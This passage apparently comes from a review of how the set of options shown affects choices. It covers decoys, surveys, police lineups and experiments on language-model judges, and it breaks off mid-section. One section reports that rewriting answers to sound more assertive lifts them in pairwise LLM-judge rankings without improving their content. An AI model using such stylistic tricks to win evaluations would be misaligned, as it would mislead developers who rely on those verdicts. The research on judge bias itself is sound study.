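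This defence is reasonable, but it implies that the effect is narrower than its reputation. Rath et al., in *Asymmetric Dominance of Perceptual Decoy*, report that Trendl and colleagues met the conditions set by Huber, Payne and Puto in a 2021 study with films as options, yet found an effect of zero. Rath et al. suggest that some recent failures violated a further condition, that the decoy be truly inferior to the target and to no other option. *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli*, a paper in Psychological Science, explores another possible boundary, between visual traits that people perceive as amounts, such as the volume of a bottle, and traits that have no natural scale, such as colour.

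Some evidence comes from real purchases. *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making* analysed a large set of UK wine sales and found that buyers favoured wines that were better and cheaper than others on offer. The preference was stronger when a wine beat more of its rivals on both counts, and much weaker among frequent buyers. But a better, cheaper wine is obviously appealing in itself, and sales records do not show what the same people would have bought from a shorter list.

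All of these choices are matters of taste or of how much risk to take. Researchers have also looked for decoy effects in questions with right answers, such as which of several rectangles is largest. Hasan et al. list perception and inference among the areas where studies have found an attraction effect, but the evidence is mixed here too. Frederick and colleagues failed to replicate one such perceptual study, and other experimenters found the opposite effect when they arranged the shapes in a triangle. Decoys can cause errors, but the nine-point figure from choices of beers and cars is a poor guide to how many, especially for judges of written answers, which seldom come with two numerical ratings.

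### One at a time or side by side

People who judge an option on its own still need something to compare it with. In 1998 the behavioural scientist Christopher Hsee described a set of dinnerware with 24 intact pieces and a larger one with the same 24, seven more intact pieces and some broken ones. People valued the smaller set more highly when each of them saw only one set, but preferred the larger set when they saw both. In a similar experiment from 1996, people would pay more for a music dictionary with 10,000 entries and an intact cover than for one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover, but only when they saw the dictionaries separately.

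Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to evaluate alone. Anyone can see that a cover is torn, but few people know whether 20,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary. The number becomes meaningful next to a dictionary with 10,000. People who judge an item alone also compare it with others of its kind. In another of Hsee's experiments, a $45 scarf seemed a more generous gift than a $55 coat, because $45 is a lot for a scarf and $55 is little for a coat.

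In 2023 Vonasch and colleagues repeated three of the 1998 experiments, and separate evaluations again favoured the lesser option in all three. The reversal in joint evaluation was less reliable, and people who saw both dinnerware sets showed no statistically significant preference for the larger one.

The dinnerware comparison comes close to having a right answer, because the larger set contains everything in the smaller one and its owner can throw the broken pieces away. Michael Birnbaum and colleagues found a clearer case in 1992. People sometimes put a higher value on a 95 percent chance of $96 with nothing otherwise than on the same chance of $96 with $24 otherwise, even though the second gamble can never pay less. So although pointwise scoring, in which a judge sees one answer at a time, protects the judge from decoys, it can score a plainly better option below a worse one.

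### Survey answers on and off the list

Survey researchers can measure how a list of options changes people's answers by asking a random half of a sample an open question and the other half the same question with a list. In the 1970s the sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser ran many of these split-sample experiments. In one, they asked what was the most important thing for children to learn to prepare them for life. About 62 percent chose "to think for themselves" when it was on the list, but only about 5 percent gave an answer of that kind without a list.

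After the 2008 US presidential election, the Pew Research Center asked voters which issue had mattered most to their vote. In the closed version of the question, interviewers read out five issues but also accepted other answers.

| | Open question | Closed question |
|---|---|---|
| Named the economy, which was on the list | 35% | 58% |
| Gave an answer that was not on the list | 43% | 8% |

Listing the economy among five issues raised its share of answers by 23 points. The share of unlisted answers changed more, falling by 35 points, and hardly any voters gave one even though they were free to. The other four listed issues gained the remaining 12 points, apart from any change in how many people gave no answer.

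The economy was already the most common answer, so the list in this poll exaggerated a real lead, but a list can also create one. In 1987 Schuman and Jacqueline Scott asked Americans about the most important problem facing the country. The closed version of the question deliberately listed four problems that people rarely mentioned, including the quality of public schools. About 2 percent of people named any of the four in the open version, but about 60 percent chose one in the closed version, even though it invited them to name a different problem if they preferred.

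These experiments show that the list changes the answer, but not which version is wrong, because there is no independent record of what mattered most to a voter. People answering an open question may leave out a concern because it doesn't come to mind, or because they don't realise that it counts as an answer. A list can remind them of it and clarify the question. AAPOR, the American association of opinion researchers, recommends open questions for finding out what is on people's minds, which is different from what they would consider most important after some thought.

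Comparisons outside split-sample experiments need more care. KFF's *What Issues Are Most Important To Voters in This Election?* found that 58 percent of likely Republican voters called the budget deficit extremely important when they rated a list of issues, which placed it second, while only 12 percent named it in answer to an open question. But a voter can rate several issues as extremely important and can name only one as the most important, so much of the gap may have nothing to do with the list.

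### Causes missing from a list

Judges who see an "other" category could use it to correct for an incomplete list. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested whether people do. A fault tree is a diagram engineers use to break down the possible causes of a failure. The researchers showed people a tree of reasons a car might not start and asked how often each branch would be responsible. The full tree had six main branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for all other problems.

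People who saw the full tree attributed about 8 percent of failures to "all other problems" and another 39 percent to the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism combined. A second group saw a tree without those three branches. The causes on the missing branches now belonged under "all other problems", so its share should have risen to about 47 percent, but it rose only to 14 percent. People gave most of the missing share to the remaining branches. The battery's share, for example, rose from 26 to 43 percent.

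The causes of car trouble are a matter of fact, unlike a favourite beer. The two groups estimated the same quantities and their averages differed, so at least one average was wrong. The experiment does not show how accurate either group was, because it did not compare their estimates with repair records. Even experienced mechanics gave too little weight to the missing branches.

### Police lineups and the missing culprit

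In a lineup, the police show a witness one suspect among several fillers, people they know to be innocent. The witness may pick the suspect, pick a filler or say that the culprit is not there. The police choose these options, and their choice of fillers can send someone to prison. *Using objective measures to examine the effect of suspect-filler similarity* (McKinley and Peterson, 2023) reports that witnesses had wrongly identified the accused in 261 of 397 US cases in which DNA evidence later cleared a convicted person.

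A filler works like a distractor in an exam. Pennekamp, Ramey and colleagues (2026) explain in *Does visual attention to diagnostic facial features predict eyewitness identification accuracy?* that choosing a filler is a relatively harmless error because the police already know that the filler is innocent. Fillers absorb some of the guesses that would otherwise fall on the suspect, and choosing one shows that the witness is guessing. In an experiment, the researchers know who committed the staged crime, so they can count every kind of mistake.

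The psychologist Gary Wells proposed that witnesses often make a relative judgment. They compare the faces with one another and pick the one that looks most like the culprit they remember, even if the resemblance is weak. In an experiment Wells reported in 1993, 200 people saw a staged crime. Half then saw a lineup of six that included the culprit, and half saw the same lineup with the culprit removed and not replaced. The experimenters warned everyone that the culprit might not be there.

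With the culprit in the lineup, 54 percent of witnesses picked the culprit and 21 percent picked nobody. If those 54 percent had picked the culprit because they recognised the face, their counterparts in the group shown the lineup without the culprit should have picked nobody, raising that figure to 75 percent. It rose only to 32 percent. Most of these counterparts picked a filler instead, and the most popular filler's share rose from 13 to 38 percent. The lineup without the culprit resembles the question about air that lists only oxygen and carbon dioxide, except that witnesses could reject every option. Most still chose the best face available.

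### Fillers that are too different

If only one person in the lineup resembles the witness's description, a witness making a relative judgment will pick that person. *A validation of the two-high threshold eyewitness identification model* (Menne, Winter and colleagues, 2022) describes the case of Marvin Anderson, who served fifteen years for a rape he did not commit. The witness had seen a colour photograph of Anderson among six black-and-white photographs of other men.

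They also reanalyse a large experiment in which Colloff and colleagues showed 8,925 people a video of a crime. Each culprit had a distinctive mark, such as a scar or a bruise. In the unfair lineups, only the suspect had the mark. In the fair lineups, the researchers either gave it to everyone or covered the same area on every face. The published counts give these percentages, with the three kinds of fair lineup combined:

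| Lineup | Suspect | Picked the suspect | Picked a filler | Picked nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | Guilty | 29% | 35% | 36% |
| Unfair | Guilty | 57% | 19% | 25% |
| Fair | Innocent | 9% | 45% | 46% |
| Unfair | Innocent | 36% | 22% | 43% |

The unfair lineup nearly doubles correct identifications but quadruples identifications of innocent suspects, so a police officer who looked only at guilty suspects might wrongly conclude that it works better. If half of all lineups contained the culprit, 76 percent of the suspects whom witnesses picked from fair lineups would be guilty, compared with 61 percent for unfair ones. The 9 percent rate for innocent suspects in fair lineups is probably an estimate, since it equals one sixth of all wrong picks from fair lineups without the culprit, which is the expected share for any one of six faces if none stands out.

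Menne and colleagues use a model to separate recognition from other reasons for picking the suspect. When the culprit is present, the witness detects this with probability d and picks the culprit. Otherwise, the witness picks the suspect with probability b because the suspect stands out. If that does not happen either, the witness guesses among the six faces with probability g, and one guess in six lands on the suspect. This gives

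P(suspect picked, culprit present) = d + (1 − d)[b + (1 − b)g/6].

When the culprit is absent, there is nobody to detect, but the witness may notice the absence with probability a and reject the lineup:

P(suspect picked, culprit absent) = (1 − a)[b + (1 − b)g/6].

For the fair lineups, the fitted values are d = 0.22, g = 0.55, a = 0.02 and b of about zero. The first formula then gives 0.22 + 0.78 × 0.55/6, or 29 percent, as in the table. For the unfair lineups, the fitted values are d = 0.32 and g = 0.43, and a value for b of about 0.32 reproduces both percentages. Recognition was somewhat better in the unfair lineups, but about a third of the witnesses who did not recognise anyone picked the suspect for standing out. In a second experiment, by Wetmore and colleagues, the fillers shared either five characteristics with the culprit or only one. The poorly matched fillers again raised b, but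 d did not change significantly.

### Fillers that are too similar

Fillers, the other people in a lineup, can also look too much like the suspect. *Lineup fairness* (Carlson, Jones and colleagues, 2019) describes an old thought experiment in which the fillers are the suspect's identical siblings, so even a witness with a perfect memory of the culprit's face could only guess. Wells and others therefore recommended "propitious heterogeneity", meaning that fillers should match the description of the culprit but otherwise differ from the suspect and from one another.

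Carlson and colleagues tested this with computer-generated faces, which let them control similarity exactly. One hundred students studied faces and then tried to find them in lineups where the faces differed only in one, two or three features, such as the eyes. The students were worst at telling the studied face from the others when only one feature varied. In a second experiment, with real faces and a video of a mock crime, witnesses were more accurate when the fillers matched a verbal description of the culprit than when they matched the suspect's appearance.

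One explanation is that witnesses who see all the faces together can ignore the features they share and concentrate on those that differ. If every face has a beard, the beard doesn't help identify the culprit, but the eyes might. If the fillers also share the suspect's eyes, the eyes no longer help either. Pennekamp and colleagues looked for this process by tracking the eye movements of 100 people, and found that people did not look less at features that all the faces shared. The witnesses may still have given those features less weight in their decisions.

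It is still unclear how closely lineup fillers should resemble the suspect. McKinley and Peterson describe an analysis of nine earlier studies in which highly similar fillers led to fewer identifications of innocent suspects than moderately similar ones, without reducing correct identifications. A later study used software to blend faces, which could make fillers more alike than ordinary photographs allow, and found that very similar fillers did reduce correct identifications. According to Pennekamp and colleagues, more recent evidence mostly favours fillers that fit the description but otherwise look unlike the suspect.

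Wrong options should match the right one on any feature that would give it away, and differ from it on whatever the judge is supposed to detect. This is hard when the option writer does not know which features the judge will use. Police officers face the same difficulty when they build a lineup from a witness's vague description.

### How many wrong options do any work

The number of faces in a lineup is a poor guide to how many of them are real alternatives. Carlson and colleagues mention a measure of effective size, which runs from 1 to 6 for a six-person lineup. In one experiment, six-person lineups whose fillers shared only one broad trait with the suspect, such as weight, scored about 1. For a witness relying on the description, these lineups were hardly different from showing the suspect alone.

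Exam researchers found much the same thing about distractors. *Three Options Are Optimal for Multiple-Choice Items* (Rodriguez, 2005) combined 80 years of studies that changed the number of options. Going from four options to three made questions only about 4 percentage points easier on average and did not make scores less reliable. This supports Haladyna's advice to write only three options, since students rarely pick the others.

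These results are averages over many exams whose questions have right answers, so they do not guarantee that an unpopular option is harmless in a particular question. The decoys in the beer and car experiments attracted about 2 percent of choices. Exam writers usually look for distractors that at least 5 percent of students choose, so by their standard these decoys would have counted as having no effect. To find out whether an option affects choices among the others, a researcher has to ask the question again without it.

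## Experiments that add or remove options before a model judge

Researchers can easily ask a model the same question with and without an option, because the model retains nothing from the earlier version and each call costs very little. Some models also output a probability for every option, so researchers can see the odds between two answers change even when the final pick stays the same.

### One extra option for Jev

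The most careful experiment of this kind tested Jev, a commercial model that TypeSafe AI announced in September 2026. Given a text, a question and a list of options, Jev returns only a probability for each option. Software can then use these probabilities, for example to send a customer's message to the right department. In October 2026, Rajput and colleagues tested whether an option's probability depends on the other options listed. They fixed their hypotheses, materials and analysis code before taking any measurements, so they could not choose an analysis to suit the results. The test took 299,463 calls and cost about seven dollars.

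The texts were 1,000 messages from bank customers, 1,000 requests of the kind people make to digital assistants, and 500 news stories as a control. Jev had to choose the label that described each text. It first chose between the right label, A, and the wrong label it had rated most probable, B. It then chose again with a third label, C, added.

Suppose a customer writes, "I can't use my card, I think someone took it." Option A is "lost or stolen card" and option B is "card not working". The third option, C, was one of five kinds: a label from another subject ("sports"), a random label from the same set ("exchange rate"), a label similar to A ("lost or stolen phone"), a label similar to B ("virtual card not working"), or a clone, which paraphrased B ("card does not work").

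The researchers measured the log-odds of A against B:

L = ln[(P(A) + 0.005) / (P(B) + 0.005)].

The small constant is there because Jev rounds its probabilities to two decimal places and often returns zero, which has no logarithm. They averaged L over lists with A first and lists with B first. The effect of C is L with C on the list minus L without it. Under Luce's formula, this effect should be zero for every kind of C. They calculated it for the 647 texts, about a quarter of the total, where A and B each had a probability of at least 5 percent.

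Jev also gives slightly different probabilities when it receives the same question twice, so some difference would appear even if C had no effect. The researchers therefore ran every list twice and subtracted the part of the squared shift that noise alone would produce:

corrected value = shift² − (r₃² + r₂²)/2.

r₃ is the difference between two runs of the three-option list, and r₂ is the difference between two runs of the two-option list. Suppose C shifts the log-odds by 0.3, and random error adds a variance of 0.01 to each run. The measured squared shift then averages 0.09 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.11. The squared difference between two runs of the same list averages 0.02, because both runs contain an error. Subtracting (0.02 + 0.02)/2 from 0.11 leaves 0.09, whose square root is the true shift of 0.3.

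The typical shifts below are square roots of the average corrected values, so shifts in opposite directions do not cancel. They can cancel in the average shift, which combines the bank messages and assistant requests and is calculated from lists with C last.

| Added option | Typical shift, bank messages (nats) | Typical shift, assistant requests (nats) | Average shift toward A (nats) | Top choice changed, bank messages |
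|---|---|---|---|---|
| From another subject | 0.20 | 0.23 | +0.05 | 5.6% |
| Random, same set | 0.20 | 0.21 | +0.03 | 5.8% |
| Similar to A | 0.31 | 0.26 | +0.01 | 5.3% |
| Similar to B | 0.32 | 0.24 | +0.10 | 5.4% |
| Paraphrase of B | 0.52 | 0.43 | +0.36 | 14.7% |

Every kind of added option shifted the log-odds, by 0.20 to 0.52 nats, compared with noise of 0.15 to 0.17 nats in the same comparisons. If Jev gives A 70 percent and B 30 percent (log-odds of 0.85), a shift of 0.3 nats up or down changes the probability of A to 76 or 63 percent. A company that automates a decision whenever Jev is at least 75 percent sure might therefore act or not act because of a label that has nothing to do with the case.

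The top choice was more stable than the probabilities. It changed in 5 to 6 percent of bank messages after the researchers added anything other than a clone, compared with 1 percent when they repeated an identical call. Accuracy hardly changed. The number of options matters less to a user who only wants the best label than to one who compares probabilities between lists.

### Paraphrases and similar options

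Luce's formula and elimination by aspects make different predictions about adding a clone, in this case a paraphrase of B. A's average probability was 66 percent before the addition. Luce's formula predicts a drop to 49 percent, while elimination by aspects predicts no change. A's average fell only to 64 percent, so Jev mostly treated the paraphrase as another version of B.

But it gave the paraphrase only 12 of the 36 percent that the two versions of B received together. A's log-odds against B alone rose by 0.37 nats, about half the 0.69 that elimination by aspects predicts for an exact copy. A's log-odds against B and the paraphrase combined fell by 0.11 nats, whereas Luce's formula predicts a fall of 0.69. Jev rated the paraphrase above the original wording in a quarter of cases, so the researchers cannot have simply chosen paraphrases that Jev disliked.

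Repeating the rival therefore lowered the right answer's probability only slightly, but it split the rival's support. If B had a narrow lead, adding a paraphrase of B could make A the top choice, even though Jev's total support for B's meaning stayed the same. Adding a clone changed the top choice in 31 percent of the bank messages where A and B were both plausible.

An option that only resembled B also took probability mainly from B, which moved the odds toward A by 0.10 nats. This partly matches the similarity effect that Tversky described in people. Options that resembled A should also have moved the odds toward B, but on average they didn't.

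### Options that receive almost no probability

A label from another subject never received more than about 0.1 percent of the probability in the main tests, yet adding it shifted the log-odds between A and B by at least 0.20 nats. The label took too little probability from A or B to explain this shift, so its presence must have changed how Jev evaluated them.

Two controls support this explanation. When Rajput and colleagues added up to 128 unrelated yes-or-no questions to the same call, the average probability of A changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, so extra text had an effect only when it was in the list of options. They also replaced the labels with neutral names such as "Option 37" and moved the wording into a description. The shifts were as large as before or larger, so the label names alone did not cause them.

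Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Consider, Then Choose*, found something similar by moving unlikely options instead of adding them. They gave the language model Qwen3-8B questions with 20 options and identified the three it rated highest when it saw each option alone. They then rearranged the other 17, leaving the top three with the same positions and letters. This changed 15 percent of the model's answers, almost as many as the 18 percent that changed when they shuffled the whole list. For a second model, Gemma 4 12B, the figures were 6 and 11 percent.

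### Longer lists

The effect on Jev grew with the length of the list. When Rajput and colleagues added labels from other subjects to A and B, the typical shift was 0.26 nats with four options, 0.68 with 32 and 1.02 with 255. With labels mostly from the same subject, the shift reached 0.80 nats. A shift of 1 nat can lower a probability of 70 percent to 46 percent or raise it to 86 percent.

The long lists of unrelated, obviously wrong labels also moved the odds against the right answer, by an average of 0.31 nats at 255 options. Accuracy over all texts fell only from 85 to 81 percent, though the list was more than a hundred times as long. Adding related, plausible labels did less damage, lowering accuracy by about 1.5 points.

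Khan, Tiwari and Kumar R (2026), in *Rigel-Ladon*, repeated the test on Laya, a small open model that also returns a probability for each option. They built each list by adding options to the previous one, and tracked the odds of the right answer against one fixed rival. The right answer's odds rose as the list grew. In a version of Laya that they had trained further, each doubling of the list added 0.16 to 0.41 nats to the log-odds calculated from the reported probabilities.

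This may be consistent with the Jev result. The Laya measurements stopped at 12 options, and Jev's average shift was also slightly positive for lists of four and eight. The tests also chose B differently. It was the strongest wrong answer in the Jev test and a random wrong answer, usually with little chance, in the Laya test. Both models violate IIA, but an option writer can't use either result to predict which way the odds will move in another model.

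Accuracy also depends on the number of options. If all wrong options were equally strong and Luce's formula held, the odds of a correct pick would be inversely proportional to the number of wrong options. On a question about which personnel department should handle a message, the further-trained Laya was right 97 percent of the time with two options, or odds of about 35 to 1. With 11 wrong options, the odds should fall to about 3 to 1, or 76 percent accuracy, but actual accuracy was 86 percent. Across the question sets, Khan and colleagues found that the odds were inversely proportional to the number of wrong options raised to a power between 0.68 and 0.88. This rule predicted accuracy well up to 24 options, but overestimated it on a list of 35 labels drawn from five kinds of question.

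The model also compared the right answer with each wrong one separately. For 22 to 38 percent of its errors on the longest lists, it chose the right answer in every one of these comparisons. Testing the wrong options one at a time would have missed these errors.

### Scoring each option separately

Rajput and colleagues compared Jev with two other systems. Kev-4B scores each option on its own, then scales the scores to add up to 1. The other system gives the language model Qwen3.5-4B-Base a prompt containing the whole list and reads off the probability the model assigns to each label. All three judged texts on which Jev had found both A and B plausible, so the accuracies below are lower than Jev's overall figures.

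| | Jev | Kev-4B | Qwen3.5-4B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical shift from one added option (nats) | 0.20–0.52 | 0.01–0.03 | 0.70–1.10 |
| Shift from a clone, A against B and clone pooled (nats) | −0.11 | −0.56 | −0.43 |
| Accuracy, 2 options | 73% | 75% | 55% |
| Accuracy, 255 options, unrelated labels added | 63% | 58% | 50% |

Kev-4B comes close to obeying Luce's formula, with the expected drawback that a paraphrase of the wrong answer took nearly as much probability from the right one as a completely new answer would have. Kev-4B was slightly more accurate than Jev with two options, but it lost the most accuracy as the list grew. When a model scores each option alone, every added option is another chance to overrate a wrong answer, and the model can't correct the mistake by comparing options.

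The researchers also tried to make Jev itself independent of the list. They asked it a separate yes-or-no question for each label, such as whether the message was about a lost or stolen card, and took the label with the highest probability of "yes". This almost removed the problem, because no added option moved the ratio of the "yes" probabilities by more than a typical 0.02 nats. But accuracy fell by 8.7 percentage points overall. With 128 options, it was 69 percent, compared with 85 percent when Jev chose from the list. Few texts had two labels tied for first place, so ties explain little of the gap.

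Independence did not guarantee accuracy because a yes-or-no question tests whether a label fits, not which label fits best. "Lost or stolen card" and "card not working" may both reasonably describe a message, so a model can truthfully answer "yes" to both. The choice then depends on small differences between two high probabilities, and a vague label that fits almost everything can beat a precise one. A model that sees both labels can look for the detail that separates them. It may also infer from the list how finely the user wants to sort the messages. A judge that always overrates one label by the same factor still satisfies IIA, because the odds between any two labels stay the same when other options are added or removed.

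Huang and colleagues measured the value of comparison more directly, using two language models and five sets of questions. When the models scored each option alone, the highest-scoring option was correct 63.3 percent of the time. When the models then compared the few highest-scoring options side by side, with each option appearing in every position, accuracy rose to 69.0 percent. The eliminated options cannot affect this comparison, but the remaining ones can still affect one another.

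A model that has learned to score options separately need not lose accuracy, however. In *Joint or Per-Option?*, Stekel (2026) trained small models on the same 150,000 questions, some to read the options together and others to score them separately. When the models started from one that could already score single documents against a search query, separate scoring beat joint reading by 2.8 points with roughly equal computing in training, on a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100. Without that head start, the difference was too small to detect, and neither approach had a clear advantage on unfamiliar tasks. Separate scoring takes more computing time, because the model has to read the text again for every option.

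### Judging longer answers

Labels are short and usually only one is right, whereas judges of essays or chatbot replies compare longer texts by less definite criteria. Tripathi and colleagues tested whether the choice set also affects these comparisons, using two Llama 3 models as judges and a public collection of prompts with several answers each. The judge ranked answers A, B and C, then A, B and D, and the researchers counted how often the order of A and B reversed.

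| Judge | C or D listed after A and B | C or D listed before A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 10.5% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.1% | 13.5% |

If the judge had a stable preference between A and B, a reversal means that at least one of the extra answers changed how it ranked them. The test has no repeated runs, so it is unclear how often a trivial change to the prompt would also reverse the order. Some of the reversals probably involve pairs between which the judge had little or no preference.

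The higher rates when the extra answer came first are less likely to be noise. Llama models process text from left to right, so an extra answer can influence how the model reads A and B only if it comes before them. An extra answer that comes last can still influence the final ranking. Similar labels also moved Jev's odds more when they came first on the list.

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, looked for the similarity effect in a larger test with better controls. They collected answers to 200 prompts from eight language models, including closely related pairs such as Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B. Four other models judged which of three answers was best. Every set included one answer from a model in a related pair and one from a model outside that pair. The third answer came from either the first model's relative or an unrelated model of about the same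 strength.

If the relatives' answers act as near-copies, the second relative should take votes mainly from the first, raising the outsider's odds against the first relative. Those log-odds rose by 0.10 nats on average (95 percent interval 0.05 to 0.16), which would turn an even choice into 52.5 to 47.5. The effect is in the same direction as in the Jev experiment, but much smaller than the effect of a paraphrase.

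Some of the similarity effect may come from pooling votes across prompts. Related models tend to do well and badly on the same prompts, so the pooled odds can shift even if every verdict follows Luce's formula, just as they can when annotators disagree. When the researchers compared odds only within the same prompt, the average effect was 0.03 nats and no longer statistically clear, though it remained clear for two of the four judges, GPT-4.1 nano and DeepSeek V3.2. The evidence for people was no stronger. In ratings by 1,396 people who each saw two to four chatbot answers at once, only one pair of related models, two versions of Claude, showed a clear similarity effect.

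### Famous wrong answers

An option writer can also change the wrong answers without changing how many there are. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) does this with PopMCQ, a test that varies how well known the wrong answers are. In one example, the right answer was Marie de' Medici, but the model DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose the more famous Marguerite of Valois.

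For each question, GPT-4o suggested 20 wrong answers, and the researchers measured the fame of each by its Wikipedia page views. They then built several four-option versions of the question with the same right answer. One version had three random wrong answers. Another had the three most famous, all better known than the right answer. In a third version, all the wrong answers were less famous than the right one. These are the accuracies on questions that require combining several facts:

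| Model | Random wrong answers | More famous than the right answer | Less famous than the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 44.9% | 45.5% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.0% | 42.0% | 41.8% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 31.2% | 31.1% | 30.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.3% | 33.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.1% | 58.7% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8% | 55.4% | 64.6% |

Abdallah and colleagues conclude that models systematically prefer famous answers, but the table only partly supports this. Claude and Gemini scored 6 to 7 points lower when the wrong answers were famous. The four smaller models did no worse, and Gemma did better. The researchers suggest that some famous names are easy to rule out because they have little to do with the question. Fame may therefore make a model more likely to choose a wrong answer in some questions and help it rule one out in others.

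The paper's most striking figures are less informative than they seem. In the version with famous wrong answers, the correlation between being right and choosing a famous option was −0.89 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. But every wrong answer in that version is more famous than the right one, so every mistake is a choice of a more famous answer, and a model that guessed at random would also show a strong negative correlation. The same construction undermines the figures for how often models chose from the more famous half of the list. Claude's figure is 50.5 percent, but the right answer is never in that half, so the figure should not exceed Claude's error rate of 41.3 percent.

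Five models also answered the questions without any options first, to test whether they knew the answers. On the questions they got right, they chose the right answer from the list with famous alternatives only 52 percent of the time. A list can therefore mislead a model that is able to produce the right answer, but this figure alone does not show that fame was the reason. Across the 22 smaller models, 29 percent of the mistakes with famous alternatives were on questions that the same model answered correctly when the alternatives were obscure. If the models had guessed at random when the alternatives were obscure, the expected figure would be 25 percent.

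The proposed remedy, which lowers the probability of famous options, raised accuracy by up to 54 points. Gains of that size depend on the test, because any rule that penalises fame will help when the least famous option is always correct. The same rule could lower accuracy on an ordinary exam, where the right answer is often the famous one.

### Decoys for models

Early studies found that language models responded to decoys, options clearly worse than only one of the others, much as the students choosing beers did. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) found decoy effects in several families of models, and stronger effects in models trained to follow instructions. In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as recruiters. Adding a decoy candidate made the models more likely to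 choose the candidate who was clearly better than the decoy. Warning the models about the decoy effect did not remove it.

Jev showed no such attraction, since adding an option similar to B moved the odds toward A. But the labels in that experiment had no attributes on which one could be clearly worse than another. "Virtual card not working", for example, is simply a different complaint from "card not working". The result therefore shows that similarity alone does not produce attraction, but leaves open how Jev would respond to a true decoy. Rajput and colleagues list that test as future work.

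Research on newer models has also examined the wording around a choice. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, asked 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, to choose between a standard product and a better, more expensive one. The options stayed the same, but the introduction varied, for example by describing the purchase as a treat or as an ordinary, practical one. Every model's choices shifted in the same direction as people's do. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to choose the expensive product when the introduction emphasized enjoyment.

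The resemblance was weaker in how the models weighed price and quality. The researchers were testing a theory that people who think of a purchase as a treat care more about quality and less about price. They checked this in ten of the models by slightly changing prices and descriptions. Only 26 percent of the combinations of model and introduction showed both effects, 12 percent showed the opposite of both, and the rest showed one without the other.

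A model can therefore make the same choice as people for different reasons, so the experiments on shoppers are an unreliable guide to which changes will sway a model judge. The introduction strongly influenced even the most advanced models tested, and letting models reason before they answered sometimes increased its influence.

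## Experiments on how answers are put side by side

Developers who use a model as a judge often show it only one or two answers at a time. This prevents a third answer from affecting the verdict, but someone still chooses whether to show an answer alone or in a pair, which answer to pair it with, and which of the two comes first.

### The same answers judged alone and in pairs

Tripathi and colleagues tested whether an irrelevant but appealing trait (a distractor feature) sways a judge more when the judge compares two answers than when it scores each one alone. The features were an assertive tone, wordy and complicated language, and flattery. The judges were four open models, one small and one large from each of the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. For pairwise judging, each judge saw the pair in both orders and could declare a tie, and the researchers combined the two results.

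In the main experiment, the judges compared pairs of chatbot answers from MT-Bench. The researchers then had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite the losing answer in each pair in one of the three styles, and ran the judgment again. They told o3-mini to change only the tone and to keep any factual errors. The table shows how often the judge switched to the rewritten answer, averaged over the three styles.

| Judge | Pointwise scoring | Pairwise judging |
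|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.3% | 32.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.8% | 37.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.2% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 8.9% | 32.3% |

Overall, about 35 percent of pairwise preferences flipped, compared with 9 percent of score-based preferences. The three styles worked about equally well, and the large judges were no less susceptible to them than the small ones.

Noise could explain part of the 35 percent of these flips, because the experiment has no control in which the judge sees the same pair twice or sees a neutral rewrite. If pairwise verdicts are noisier, noise could also explain part of the gap. The questions are also open-ended, so a reader might reasonably find a more confident answer better.

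A second experiment tested judges in a setting where style clearly should not count. Each of its 400 prompts combined a question with three formatting rules, such as a number of paragraphs or a list of required keywords, and the judges had to assess only the formatting. Software confirmed that the answers obeyed all three rules both before and after restyling, so the correct verdict was a tie. In pointwise scoring, the judges gave the two versions identical scores in 85 to 93 percent of cases. In pairwise judging, they declared a tie in only 2 to 7 percent of cases, although the prompt allowed ties, and they tended to prefer the restyled version.

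In pairwise comparisons, the two large judges chose between an answer that followed every rule and one that broke one or two. They picked the better answer much less often when the worse one was made to sound more assertive. Their pointwise scores were about as accurate with or without the change in tone.

### What an answer's author can gain

Someone writing an answer can exploit this without knowing what the rival answer says, as long as the style is likely to stand out. Tripathi and colleagues showed this on a leaderboard of the six MT-Bench models by rewriting the answers of the three lowest-ranked models, GPT-3.5, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B, to sound more assertive. All three rose considerably in the pairwise ranking, although their answers contained nothing new. The pointwise ranking changed less. Developers who train a model on such pairwise verdicts would reward the same change in tone,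 even if they didn't intend to.

But the pointwise ranking, though hard to manipulate, wrongly placed GPT-4, the most capable of the six models, in its bottom three.

Different judges also favor different styles. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, published in October 2026, tested two language-model judges from 2024 and five from 2026. GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padded answers, while the 2026 judges penalized them. An emotional tone still affected the 2026 judges, and in many comparisons they turned against an answer after the researchers added an invented citation to it. The long, elaborate answers that pleased the judges in Tripathi and colleagues' study might lose with a current judge. All of these tests were pairwise, so they don't show whether the newer judges would resist such cues better when scoring answers one at a time.

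### Differences that scores hide

The main argument for pairwise judging is that pointwise scores often fail to separate answers that really differ. Landesberg measured this in March 2026 on 5,000 prompts from Arena, with four answers to each from closely related Llama models. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100, and the highest-scoring one won. Landesberg compared the quality of these winners, according to stored reference scores, with the best and the average result possible:

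recovery = (judge's picks − random picks) / (best possible picks − random picks).

GPT-5 had a recovery of 21.0 percent, on a scale where a judge that picks at random scores zero and one that always finds the best answer scores 100 percent.

One reason was that GPT-5 produced many ties. It used only about 20 of the scale's 101 points and gave both answers the same score in 67 percent of pairs, whereas the reference scores were equal in 16 percent. In a sample of 500 prompts, at least two answers shared the top score for 99 percent of prompts, so the final choice was random.

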